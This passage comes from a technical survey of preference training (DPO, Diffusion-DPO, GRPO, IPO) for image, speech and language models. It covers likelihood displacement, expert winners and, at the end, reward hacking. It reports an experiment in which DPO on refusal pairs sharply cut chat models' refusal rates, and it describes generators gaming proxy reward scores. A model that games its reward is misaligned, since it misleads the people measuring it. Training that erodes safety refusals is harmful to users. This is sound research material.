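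Having a good reward model and enough compute to generate new outputs thus favours reinforcement learning, at least for text. DPO is more attractive when the reward model would be weak or generation takes a lot of compute, provided that the preference pairs cover the kinds of output the trained model will produce.

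## Preference training for images and speech

The DPO loss needs the probability that the trained model and the reference model each give to a finished output. A language model gets it by multiplying next-token probabilities. A diffusion model, however, makes an image through a series of less and less noisy versions, and countless different series can end in the same image. The image's probability is a sum over all these series, which has far too many terms to compute. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) gives this as the reason developers can't apply DPO directly to diffusion models. Diffusion-DPO, a method by Wallace and colleagues, replaces the probabilities with denoising errors, which are easy to compute.

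### From probabilities to denoising errors

Liu and colleagues set out the derivation, which begins by treating the whole series of noisy images as the output, instead of the final image alone. Each denoising step draws the next image from a normal distribution around a predicted mean, so a computer can calculate the probability of a single step. The log-ratio in the DPO loss then becomes a sum of log-ratios, one for each step.

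The loss still contains an average over every series that could have led to the given image. Diffusion-DPO moves this average outside the loss. Because the logistic loss is convex, the loss at an average margin is never larger than the average of the separate losses (Jensen's inequality). For example, if one step favours the chosen image by 4 and another by 0, the loss at the average margin of 2 is 0.127, while the two separate losses average 0.356. Training minimises the average of the separate losses because it can do so with one randomly chosen step at a time. As a side effect, a large margin at one step compensates less for a missing margin at another.

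Training also needs noisy versions of each image. Working out which ones the model would have produced while generating that image is again intractable, so Diffusion-DPO adds random noise to the finished image, as in pretraining. With this approximation, the new loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the original.

For bell curves of fixed width, log-probabilities are squared errors up to a scale factor. Write $e=\lVert\hat\epsilon-\epsilon\rVert^2$ for the squared error in predicting the added noise, with $w$ for the chosen image (the winner) and $l$ for the rejected one (the loser). The loss for one pair at one noise level is

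$$L=-\ln\sigma\Bigl(-\beta\bigl[(e^w_\theta-e^w_{\mathrm{ref}})-(e^l_\theta-e^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\bigr]\Bigr),$$

up to a weight that depends on the noise level. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) multiplies β by this weight and by the number of denoising steps, and Wang and colleagues note that developers often keep the weight constant. The implicit reward of an image is now $e_{\mathrm{ref}}-e_\theta$, which measures how much better the trained model denoises it than the reference model does.

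Suppose β is 5,000 and the reference model's errors are 0.1000 on the winner and 0.1200 on the loser. The table compares the reference with two possible trained models.

| Model | Error on the winner | Error on the loser | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1000 | 0.1200 | 0.693 |
| Model A | 0.0998 | 0.1201 | 0.201 |
| Model B | 0.1010 | 0.1213 | 0.201 |

For model A, the winner's error has changed by −0.0002 and the loser's by +0.0001. The difference is −0.0003, and multiplying it by −5,000 gives a margin of 1.5. The model therefore predicts an 82% chance that people choose the winner, and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18. The β of 5,000 is much larger than the 0.1 common for language models because the changes in error are tiny and because β includes the step count and time weight, which this formula doesn't write separately.

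Diffusion-DPO thus uses squared error again, but as a relative measure. An L2 loss for enlargement is low only if the output is close to the reference image, whereas the Diffusion-DPO loss is low if the error, compared with the reference model's, has fallen more, or risen less, on the winner than on the loser. Model B denoises both images worse than the reference model does, yet its loss is the same as model A's. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) describes this as a gap between relative alignment and absolute control of the error.

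The error also depends on the random noise drawn. Lai and colleagues add the same noise to both images, which cancels part of this randomness. They also describe a simplified loss without the logarithm and σ, which leaves only the weighted difference between the two changes in error. A pair's weight then no longer depends on how well the model already separates its two images. Rafailov and colleagues had found that removing this dependence could make a language model degenerate, so the simplification may be risky.

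Diffusion-DPO also applies the same preference at every noise level, which is questionable because an image's layout settles early, at high noise, and its fine detail later, at low noise. If someone chooses a picture of a lighthouse for its composition even though the rejected one has better brickwork, the loss will still push the model away from that brickwork at the low-noise steps. Liu and colleagues list several variants that let the preference differ between steps.

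Training on pairs also discards information when developers have many scored images for one prompt. Wang and colleagues' method, Diffusion LAIR, uses the whole group. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1 and subtracts the average share from each. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 (at a temperature setting of 1), and then weights of 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24. Training raises the implicit reward of images with positive weights and lowers it for the others, while a squared penalty gives each image a finite target. The DPO loss sets no such target for a pair because it keeps falling as the margin grows. Wang and colleagues report better results than strong pairwise methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, but the scores came from a reward model rather than people.

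Diffusion-DPO soon moved from research into use. According to Liu and colleagues, the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied it to their large base models.

### Generating and scoring during training

Diffusion-DPO learns from existing images, whereas online training applies reinforcement learning to new images, which the current model generates and a reward model scores throughout the run. Liu and colleagues trace this online approach to methods such as DDPO, by Black and colleagues. DDPO treats each denoising step as a separate decision, so it can use the exact probability of each step and doesn't need the probability of the whole image. DPOK, by Fan and colleagues, adds a KL penalty and scores images with ImageReward.

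Many newer image generators use flow matching, which makes preference training harder. As *LaDi-RL* (2026) summarises it, flow matching mixes an image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\,x_1$, and the network learns to predict the direction $x_1-x_0$ with a squared-error loss. Generation is normally deterministic once the initial noise is drawn, so its steps contain no random choices that an update could make more or less probable.

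*Flow-GRPO* (2025) solves this by adding fresh noise during generation. *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the noisy process is mathematically equivalent to the original, so in theory the model produces the same distribution of images. But each step is now a random draw with a known probability, so Flow-GRPO can use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm also used for language models.

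GRPO generates a group of images for the same prompt and compares each score with the rest of the group. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general recipe, in which image $i$ with score $R_i$ has the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Four images with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, so their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The update makes the denoising steps that produced the last image more probable and those that produced the first two less probable. Every step of an image gets the same advantage, even if a single bad step spoiled the image.

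Subtracting the mean removes the arbitrary constant that a Bradley–Terry reward model leaves in the scores for each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, makes small differences between scores count as much as large ones. Scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05 give the same four advantages as scores of 3, 4, 5 and 8, although the smaller differences may only be errors in the reward model.

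GRPO also limits how far one batch of images can move the model. It divides each step's current probability by its probability when the model generated the image. If the limit is 20%, making a step in a good image more probable stops improving the objective once this ratio reaches 1.2. The objective also includes the usual KL penalty.

The reward doesn't have to come from human choices. *Flow-GRPO* uses PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues trained on users' choices, but it also uses the accuracy of text in the images, which text-recognition software can check.

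DiffusionNFT, a 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues, also generates and scores images during training, but it doesn't need step probabilities and so can omit added noise during generation. It then adds noise to the finished images, as in pretraining, and computes the squared error of the model's predictions. Training moves the predictions towards those that fit high-scoring images and away from those that fit low-scoring ones. Like Diffusion-DPO, it expresses preferences through denoising errors, but it uses new images from the current model.

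### Enlarging photographs

Preference training can't simply replace L2 loss in an ordinary enlargement network. Such a network always gives the same output for the same input, so it can't supply two candidates to compare, and it has no probabilities to adjust. *Test-Time Preference Optimization for Image Restoration* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that many restoration networks are deterministic in this way. Its method leaves the network unchanged and works on the output. Diffusion models make slightly altered versions of the restored photograph, automatic metrics or a person select the best and the worst, and a further denoising run steers towards the best and away from the worst. On photographs denoised by the network SwinIR, this raised the automatic quality score Q-Align from 3.98 to 4.32. NIQE, where lower is better, worsened slightly, from 4.16 to 4.30.

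In *DP2O-SR*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) started instead from image generators that already sample their outputs. They adapted Stable Diffusion 2 (0.8 billion parameters) and FLUX (12 billion) to enlarge images. They artificially degraded 30,000 sharp photographs and had each model produce up to 64 restorations of every photograph, changing only the random noise.

The researchers ranked the restorations using nine automatic metrics. Three of them, including LPIPS, compare an image with the original, and the other six use only the restored image. The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 within each group of restorations, averaged the two kinds separately and weighted the two averages equally. Training only on the metrics that use the original gave overly smooth images, while training only on the other six encouraged invented detail. For the smaller model, the eight best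 and eight worst of 32 restorations of each photograph could form 64 pairs. For the larger model, the four best and four worst of 64 restorations could form 16 pairs.

The models then trained for 1,000 steps on the Diffusion-DPO loss, with more weight on pairs whose scores differed widely. In a separate test, the weighting raised the average reward only slightly, from 0.645 to 0.651. The table shows results on 100 artificially degraded test photographs.

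| Metric | Smaller model, before | After | Larger model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ (no original, higher is better) | 71.66 | 74.87 | 72.28 | 75.06 |
| LPIPS (with original, lower is better) | 0.433 | 0.427 | 0.426 | 0.419 |
| AFINE-FR (with original, lower is better) | −1.143 | −0.896 | −1.016 | −0.834 |
| NIMA (no original, not in the reward, higher is better) | 5.39 | 5.64 | 5.45 | 5.60 |
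| PSNR (with original, not in the reward, higher is better) | 22.46 | 21.48 | 21.26 | 21.27 |

The improvement in NIMA suggests that the models did more than exploit the nine metrics they trained on. But an improvement in the average reward can hide a decline in one of its metrics. AFINE-FR got worse for both models, even though its weight in the reward was twice that of any metric that scores images without a reference.

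The smaller model's PSNR fell by 0.98 dB, which means about 25% more squared error. Wu and colleagues attribute such losses to the perception–distortion tradeoff. But the larger model's PSNR didn't fall, and its other scores rose about as much as the smaller model's. This is possible if the larger model had not yet reached the theoretical limit.

Preference training also made the restorations more alike. On a separate set of real photographs, the standard deviation of MUSIQ scores across ten restorations of the same input fell from 1.79 to 0.81 for the smaller model. The researchers interpret this as greater reliability, since the worst restorations improved most. The reduced variation also fits preference training's tendency to concentrate on the highest-scoring outputs.

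People also preferred the preference-trained model's results to the original model's, choosing them in 67.5% of comparisons for the smaller model and 69.5% for the larger one. Ten viewers per model looked at 20 degraded photographs and chose the best high-quality version of each. With so few viewers and photographs, either figure could easily be off by several points. The viewers didn't see the sharp originals, so they couldn't have noticed convincing detail that was wrong.

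### Cleaning up speech

Speech enhancement removes noise and echo from a recording. *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2025) applied DPO to a speech enhancement system built on language models. One model predicts tokens for the content of the clean speech, a second predicts tokens for its sound, and a decoder turns those into audio. The second model outputs next-token probabilities, so the original DPO loss works without the denoising errors that image models require.

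The second model first learned, over 44,000 steps, to reproduce clean recordings token by token. The researchers then used the model to generate 32 candidate versions of each training recording and scored them with UTMOS, a network that predicts the average rating listeners would give. They used the four highest-scoring candidates as preferred outputs and the four lowest-scoring as rejected ones. DPO training, with β at 0.1, took 400 steps on a single GPU. The researchers call the resulting system GSEPF.

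The experiment compared DPO alone with more of the original next-token training and with a combination of both losses. Speaker similarity measures how closely the voice matches the one in the clean recording.

| Further training | UTMOS, with echo | UTMOS, without echo | Speaker similarity, with echo | Speaker similarity, without echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 3.91 | 0.445 | 0.691 |
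| Next-token loss | 2.10 | 3.91 | 0.452 | 0.691 |
| DPO | 3.18 | 4.21 | 0.454 | 0.651 |
| Both | 2.86 | 4.17 | 0.477 | 0.667 |

More next-token training achieved almost nothing, so the gains came from the preference loss and not just from 400 extra steps. The headline improvement of 56%, from 2.03 to 3.18, is the most favourable case in the table because it uses recordings with echo, DPO alone and scores from UTMOS, the same predictor that labelled the pairs. Without echo, UTMOS rose by only 8%. NISQA, a quality predictor not used in training, rose by 19% with echo and 4% without.

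On recordings without echo, DPO also made the voice less like the speaker's. Adding the next-token loss recovered some of the similarity but slightly reduced quality. This reconstruction-style loss helps preserve the speaker's voice because it compares the output with the clean recording, which UTMOS doesn't do.

Twenty listeners compared the original system with the version trained on both losses, using 30 recordings without echo. The new version got 378 of the 600 votes (63%) and won on 23 of the 30 recordings. This is the best evidence that the method improved speech for human listeners, but it doesn't cover recordings with echo, where the predicted gains were much larger.

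In another experiment, Li and colleagues used the true clean recording as the preferred output instead of the model's single best candidate. UTMOS on recordings with echo was 2.06, compared with 2.95 using the model's candidate, even though the clean recording is the goal. They suggest that preferring the clean recording pushes the model in the same direction as the next-token loss, which had already stopped helping.

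This may not hold for speech in general. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes SpeechAlign, a speech-generation study that always treated real speech as preferred and synthetic speech as rejected. In that study, both DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO did better than ordinary fine-tuning. DPO improved the model through the third round of training, then made it worse in the fourth.

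### Training on people's choices

DP2O-SR and GSEPF took their training preferences from automatic metrics rather than new human choices. UTMOS and many of the image metrics had themselves been trained on human ratings, but of other images and recordings. The obvious reason to use metrics is speed. DP2O-SR trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 1,024 pairs, or about a million pairs in total. People would need about 7,000 hours to judge that many at 25 seconds each, the average time per comparison in the study of computer-generated gestures. The metrics scored 1.92 million images in 72 hours.

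Human choices are more common in training for image generation. Wang and colleagues describe Diffusion-DPO as learning directly from human preference data. Liu and colleagues report significant gains in human evaluations for SD3-Turbo, a fast generator whose developers used DPO-trained models to help build it. Ban and colleagues trained their generator partly with a reward model fitted to Arena votes, and live voters preferred the result to the original. For restoration, Li, Li and colleagues found no public preference dataset in 2025.

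Broukhim and colleagues screened about 500 papers on audio and found that 30, or about 6%, used preference learning. Half of those were about analysing emotion, mostly recognising it in speech, and only nine were about generating audio. The 6% applies to the papers screened, not to all audio research. The search ended in March 2025, covered only the more cited preprints and didn't include "speech" as a search term.

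The survey lists 11 recent systems that trained on rewards or preferences, and only four of them used labels from people. For the music generator MusicRL, annotators compared pairs of clips, and a reward model learned from their choices. MusicRL combined the reward model's score with automatic scores for sound quality and fit to the text prompt. Annotators agreed only 60% of the time, compared with 75% for text summaries, so each choice carried less information about what other listeners would like.

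For BATON, a diffusion model that generates sounds from text, people made a simpler judgment, marking each clip yes or no or skipping it. A reward model trained on these labels then adjusted the diffusion model's squared-error loss. Listeners rated the faithfulness of BATON's output on a five-point scale. MusicRL and BATON used people both to label the training data and to test the results, while DP2O-SR and GSEPF used them only for testing.

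## When training on pairs makes outputs worse

Preference training can make a model worse even when every label is correct. One cause is likelihood displacement, where the model becomes less likely to produce the preferred output even as the DPO loss falls.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has lowered the winner's log-probability by 2 nats and the loser's by 12. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, and losing 2 of them divides a probability by about 7.4. The margin is

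$$0.1\times\bigl[(-2)-(-12)\bigr]=1,$$

and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to $-\ln\sigma(1)=0.313$. If the reference model gave each of the two outputs a probability of 30%, the winner now has 4% and the loser almost nothing. The other 96% has gone to outputs that nobody judged, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that such outputs get no preference signal. A model that kept the winner at 30% and lowered the loser by 10 nats would have exactly the same loss.

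Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred outputs while the loss also falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to outputs that are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. The effect is common; *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as on the training pairs.

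### Why the winner loses probability

If a model could set every output's score independently, training on a single pair would always make the winner more likely, because each step would raise the winner's score and lower the loser's by the same amount. Real networks can't set scores independently. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of the hidden state with that token's own list, so any change to the hidden state changes the scores of all tokens.

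For example, suppose a model learns to prefer "No" to "Never", and each token's list has only two numbers. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of No's list minus Never's, which is (−1, 1).

| Token | Its list | Change in score per step | Probability at first | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (winner) | (1, 1) | 0 | 85% | 53.3% | 13.5% |
| Never (loser) | (2, 0) | −2 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
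| Yes | (−1, 1) | +2 | 10% | 46.3% | 86.5% |

The gap between No and Never widens by 2 nats at each step, so the loss keeps falling. But No and Never have similar meanings, so subtracting one list from the other cancels much of what they share and leaves a direction that happens to favour Yes.

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained each model on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers, and recorded the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, averaged over ten runs. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, and variants of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and made "No", "Never" and "Maybe" more likely. Training the same model to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from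 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability went to other spellings of "yes".

Longer outputs add another source of displacement. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the effect comes from pairs with a low edit distance, meaning that a few changes turn one text into the other, as with two worked sums that differ in a single digit. The tokens before that digit cancel out of the margin. The tokens after it are the same in both texts but follow slightly different contexts, and training has to make them more likely in one context than in the other. A network that treats the two contexts alike can easily make those tokens less likely in both.

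Razin and colleagues agree that similarity matters but measure it inside the model. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over all positions of the winner and the loser, their score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

They sorted two public preference datasets by this score, took sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking and trained a model on each set. The winners' log-probability rose with low-scoring pairs and fell with high-scoring ones, dropping further as the score increased. Edit distance did not predict the effect on these datasets, but Pal and colleagues' explanation may still hold for data made up of near-identical pairs.

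Displacement did the most damage in a safety test. Razin and colleagues had chat models write two replies to each harmful request, and labeled a refusal as preferred over a compliant answer. In more than 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner, though picking at random gave similar results. DPO training on these pairs lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Few of the labels can explain the drop, because a compliant answer was never preferred over a refusal. Training lowered the probability of one refusal to separate it from another, and much of that probability moved to compliant answers.

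Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an ordinary next-token loss on the winner, as Pal and colleagues and others had proposed, also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. However, filtering can discard most of the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and uses them for ordinary fine-tuning instead of the DPO loss. It also tested Cal-DPO, an earlier remedy for displacement, on Llama-3-8B. Cal-DPO scored less than half as high as plain DPO on both alignment measures (4.56 against 9.37, and 7.45 against 16.77), so a method designed to prevent displacement does not necessarily give better outputs.

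### Unanimous votes and IPO

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) analyses a different problem, caused by pairs on which nearly everyone agrees. DPO and reinforcement learning with a Bradley–Terry reward both maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and so does going from 99% to about 99.33%. The log-odds grow without limit as a win becomes certain, while the KL penalty for dropping an output entirely is finite. As votes approach unanimity, the penalty therefore does less to keep the model close to the reference model, whatever the penalty's weight β.

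The votes can be unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three randomly chosen voters will all choose it about 51% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning often avoids the worst of this because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite, whereas DPO loses that protection.

Their reply is IPO, which rewards the probability of winning instead of the log-odds. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the loss for a recorded pair, which in the notation used for DPO is

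$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\ln\frac{p_\theta(x_w)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)}-\ln\frac{p_\theta(x_l)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)}.$$

With β = 0.1, IPO's target for $h$ is 5 nats. The pair whose winner lost 2 nats and whose loser lost 12 has $h=10$, so IPO would narrow the gap, whereas DPO would keep widening it. When votes on a pair conflict, the squared loss leads to the average of the targets. If 75% choose A and 25% choose B, that average is $0.75(5) + 0.25(-5) = 2.5$, which matches the odds of about 12 to 1 calculated earlier for IPO.

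A fixed target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO can reach zero loss with the pair still in the wrong order. If the loser's log-probability starts 6 nats above the winner's under the reference model, and the target is a gain of 5 nats, meeting the target leaves the loser about 2.7 times as probable as the winner.

IPO does not prevent likelihood displacement either. If the winner's log-probability falls by 2 nats and the loser's by 7, then $h=5$ and the loss is zero. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out more generally that IPO controls the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities but not each probability, and Razin and colleagues found similar displacement when they repeated their experiments with IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues support IPO over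 DPO with evidence from small illustrative problems, not full-sized generative models.

### Growing errors in diffusion models

Diffusion-DPO compares changes in denoising error, so displacement appears as a rise in error on both images. A model can raise its error on the loser almost without limit, but it can't reduce its error on the winner below zero.

*Diffusion-SDPO* reports this pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.5, trained on Pick-a-Pic. Over 2,000 steps, the margin widened as intended, but the errors on winners and losers both tended to rise. The images developed oversaturated colours and texture artefacts. Scores from two reward models rose early in training, then levelled off or fell.

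The proposed safeguard reduces the loser's influence when it would harm the winner. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two errors with respect to the network's output. The method multiplies the loser's gradient by

$$\lambda=(1-\mu)\,\frac{\lVert g_w\rVert^2}{g_w\cdot g_l},$$

with an upper limit of 1, and leaves the loser's gradient unchanged if $g_w\cdot g_l$ is zero or negative. The setting μ, between 0 and 1, makes the method more cautious.

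Suppose $g_w=(1,0)$ and $g_l=(2,1)$. To a first approximation, a small step of size η changes the winner's error by $-\eta(1-2\lambda)$. With λ = 1, as in ordinary Diffusion-DPO, the error rises by η. With λ = 0.5, it stays the same. With μ = 0.9, the value used for Stable Diffusion 1.5, λ is 0.05 and the error falls by 0.9η. The approximation leaves out the curvature of the loss and treats changes in the output as if they were changes in the network's parameters, so the winner's error can still rise even when λ is below 0.5.

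The table gives average scores from two reward models for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its larger successor, SDXL.

| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2088 | −0.047 | 0.2290 | 0.905 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.2168 | 0.662 | 0.2228 | 0.853 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.171 | 0.2288 | 1.016 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.2174 | 0.621 | 0.2308 | 1.033 |

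The safeguard helped both models, though no people judged the images. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ordinary fine-tuning, which uses no rejected images, did about as well. λ was often small, so much of the safeguard's benefit there may have come from largely ignoring the rejected images. On SDXL, ordinary fine-tuning made the scores worse, and the comparisons were useful. Plain Diffusion-DPO also beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 without further training, so the rising error did not cancel the gain.

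Diffusion LAIR, Wang and colleagues' method for training on groups of scored images, limits the error with a squared penalty that gives each image its own target for the implicit reward. The target is $Nw_i/(2\lambda)$ for a group of $N$ images, where $w_i$ is the image's weight and λ is here the strength of the penalty. For three images with weights of 0.33, −0.09 and −0.24 and λ = 1, the targets are 0.50, −0.13 and −0.36. To meet these targets, the model must denoise the best image better than the reference model does, and it can't keep increasing the worst image's error. IPO, by contrast, fixes only the gap between two outputs. A network with shared parameters may still miss LAIR's targets.

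### Winners that the model would not produce

Developers can use expert examples as winners and the model's own outputs as losers. This avoids having to rank candidates, and it can expose the model to outputs it would never have generated. But the model may initially assign such a winner a low probability, and the DPO loss can fall without raising that probability. In Li, Hou and colleagues' speech-enhancement experiment, clean recordings worked much less well as winners than the model's own best candidates.

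In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tested this with systems that read text aloud by predicting speech tokens. Their main model was CosyVoice, which has 300 million parameters. In each pair, the winner was a real recording from LibriTTS, a collection of read English speech, converted into the model's tokens, and the loser was the model's reading of the same text. Each run made two passes over about 36,000 utterances. They measured intelligibility by transcribing the generated speech with a speech recognition program and computing the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the text.

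They compared four losses. DPO and weighted preference optimization (WPO), which gives more weight to pairs that the current model finds probable, both depend on the margin. The other two act on the winner and the loser separately. With $u=\beta\ln(p_\theta/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each output, they are

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}}=1-\sigma(u_w)+\sigma(u_l),$$

$$L_{\text{NCA}}=-\ln\sigma(u_w)-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(-u_w)-\tfrac12\ln\sigma(-u_l).$$

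In the example with β = 0.1, the loss for APO-zero, a form of anchored preference optimization, is 0.781 if the winner's log-probability falls by 2 nats and the loser's by 12. It is 0.769 if the winner's stays the same and the loser's falls by 10. DPO's loss is the same in both cases. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) also gives the winner a finite target, $u_w=\ln 2$, so it doesn't reward raising the winner's log-probability beyond that point.

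The table shows word error rates on the LibriTTS and SEED test sets, and the average change in log-probability per token for the recordings and for the original model's outputs.

| Loss | β | Word errors, LibriTTS | Word errors, SEED | Change for recordings | Change for own outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 3.87% | 4.27% | – | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59% | 6.33% | −0.348 | −1.448 |
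| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78% | 63.02% | −3.473 | −22.301 |
| WPO | 0.1 | 4.81% | 6.58% | −0.295 | −1.191 |
| WPO | 0.01 | 25.57% | 49.08% | −3.467 | −8.446 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73% | 3.70% | +0.083 | −0.516 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77% | 3.77% | +0.056 | −9.243 |
| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76% | 3.74% | +0.033 | −0.420 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67% | 3.39% | +0.061 | −7.078 |

DPO made the model's output less intelligible at β = 0.1 and ruined it at β = 0.01, where the tokens of the preferred recordings became on average about 32 times less probable. With a smaller β, each pair keeps its influence for longer, because reaching a margin of 5 takes a gap of 50 nats at β = 0.1 and 500 nats at β = 0.01. A smaller β also shrinks each gradient, but the Adam optimiser used here largely cancels such a constant factor, so training probably continued at nearly full speed for much longer.

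Making the losers, the model's earlier outputs, less likely did not by itself make outputs worse. At β = 0.01, APO-zero lowered their probability more than WPO did, yet its word error rate on LibriTTS was 3.77%, compared with 25.57% for WPO. The losses differed in whether they made the winners more likely. At β = 0.1, 99.8% of the test recordings became more likely under APO-zero and 96.0% under NCA, but none did under DPO or WPO.

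These results cover only two values of β, with one model and one source of winners. They are point estimates, so small differences such as 3.67% against 3.77% mean little, though sampling error is unlikely to explain a rise to nearly 30%. The same β also doesn't make different losses equally strong. All the quality measures were automatic. Real recordings lost most of their advantage in intelligibility when converted into the model's tokens, so the supposed winner was not always clearly better.

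Vu and colleagues also tried using speech from a stronger synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS, as the winners in place of the recordings. DPO at β = 0.1 lowered the log-probability of these new winners by 0.318 per token, almost as much as with the recordings, but the word error rate improved from 3.87% to 3.27% on LibriTTS and from 4.27% to 2.60% on SEED. In GPT-SoVITS, the other model they tested, APO-zero made the real recordings more probable, yet the error rate on LibriTTS rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. Whether displacement occurs is therefore not enough to show whether training improved the outputs.

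The synthetic winners may have helped because they were closer to what CosyVoice would produce. Before preference training, CosyVoice's average loss per token was 2.73 on the real recordings and 2.51 on its own outputs for the same texts. Its loss was 2.26 on the Qwen3-TTS speech, compared with 2.53 on its own outputs. GPT-SoVITS also assigned the synthetic speech a higher probability than the recordings, and DPO raised its LibriTTS error rate to 18.12% with recordings but lowered it to 7.54% with synthetic speech. However, the clarity of the synthetic speech could also explain the benefit, because its error rate stayed low after conversion into CosyVoice's tokens.

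Vu and colleagues tried to make the winners more like the model's own outputs by keeping the first part of an expert example and letting the model continue it. After one pass over these mixed examples, they used full expert examples as winners and fresh outputs from the partly trained model as losers. With real recordings, this lowered CosyVoice's word error rate after DPO from 4.59% to 4.26%, which was still worse than the original model's. With synthetic speech, the first stage lowered the error rate from 3.91% to 3.19% on a shared set of 1,000 utterances, and the second raised it to 4.23%. The researchers give a 95% interval of 0.68 to 1.50 points for this 1.04-point increase, which covers variation between test speakers but not between training runs. They suggest that the second stage may have trained the model away from what it had just learned, because its own improved outputs were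 now the losers.

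## Reward hacking

Even with correct labels, training can go wrong if it relies on a score that only approximates what people want. In reward hacking, a proxy such as a predicted preference score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stagnates or falls. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition that requires the true objective to get worse. A typical case is an image generator that oversaturates every picture because the reward model gives vivid colours high scores.

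Reward hacking differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. Suppose fine-tuning raises a generator's average score from 5 to 8 on the training prompts. If the score on new prompts is still 5, the generator has overfitted, and training on more prompts should help. If the score on new prompts is also 8, but people prefer the images it made before fine-tuning, the generator has hacked the reward, and more prompts would not help. Lambert calls this a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem. That is true of the generator, but the reward model's errors often come from poor generalisation, because training leads the generator to produce outputs unlike any that people compared.

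If users like warmer colours, a generator that shifts towards them has improved, so a change of style is not in itself reward hacking. Ban and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model drifted towards photorealism, which does no harm when the prompt asks for a photograph. But when a prompt asked for the storybook style of the illustrator Elsa Beskow, the fine-tuned model made the picture look like a photograph, while the original model kept the requested style. The proxy score cannot distinguish harmless changes of style from harmful ones, so someone has to compare the images with the prompt or with each other.

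### How selection favours errors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start from a simple case in which the proxy score $\hat X$ is the true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$. If both follow bell curves with mean 0, the expected quality of an output with proxy score $\hat x$ is

$$E[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\hat x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

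When quality and scoring error have equal variances, an output that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and the other 1.5 is expected error. A developer who draws 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score gets, on average, a score of 4.58 and a quality of 2.29.

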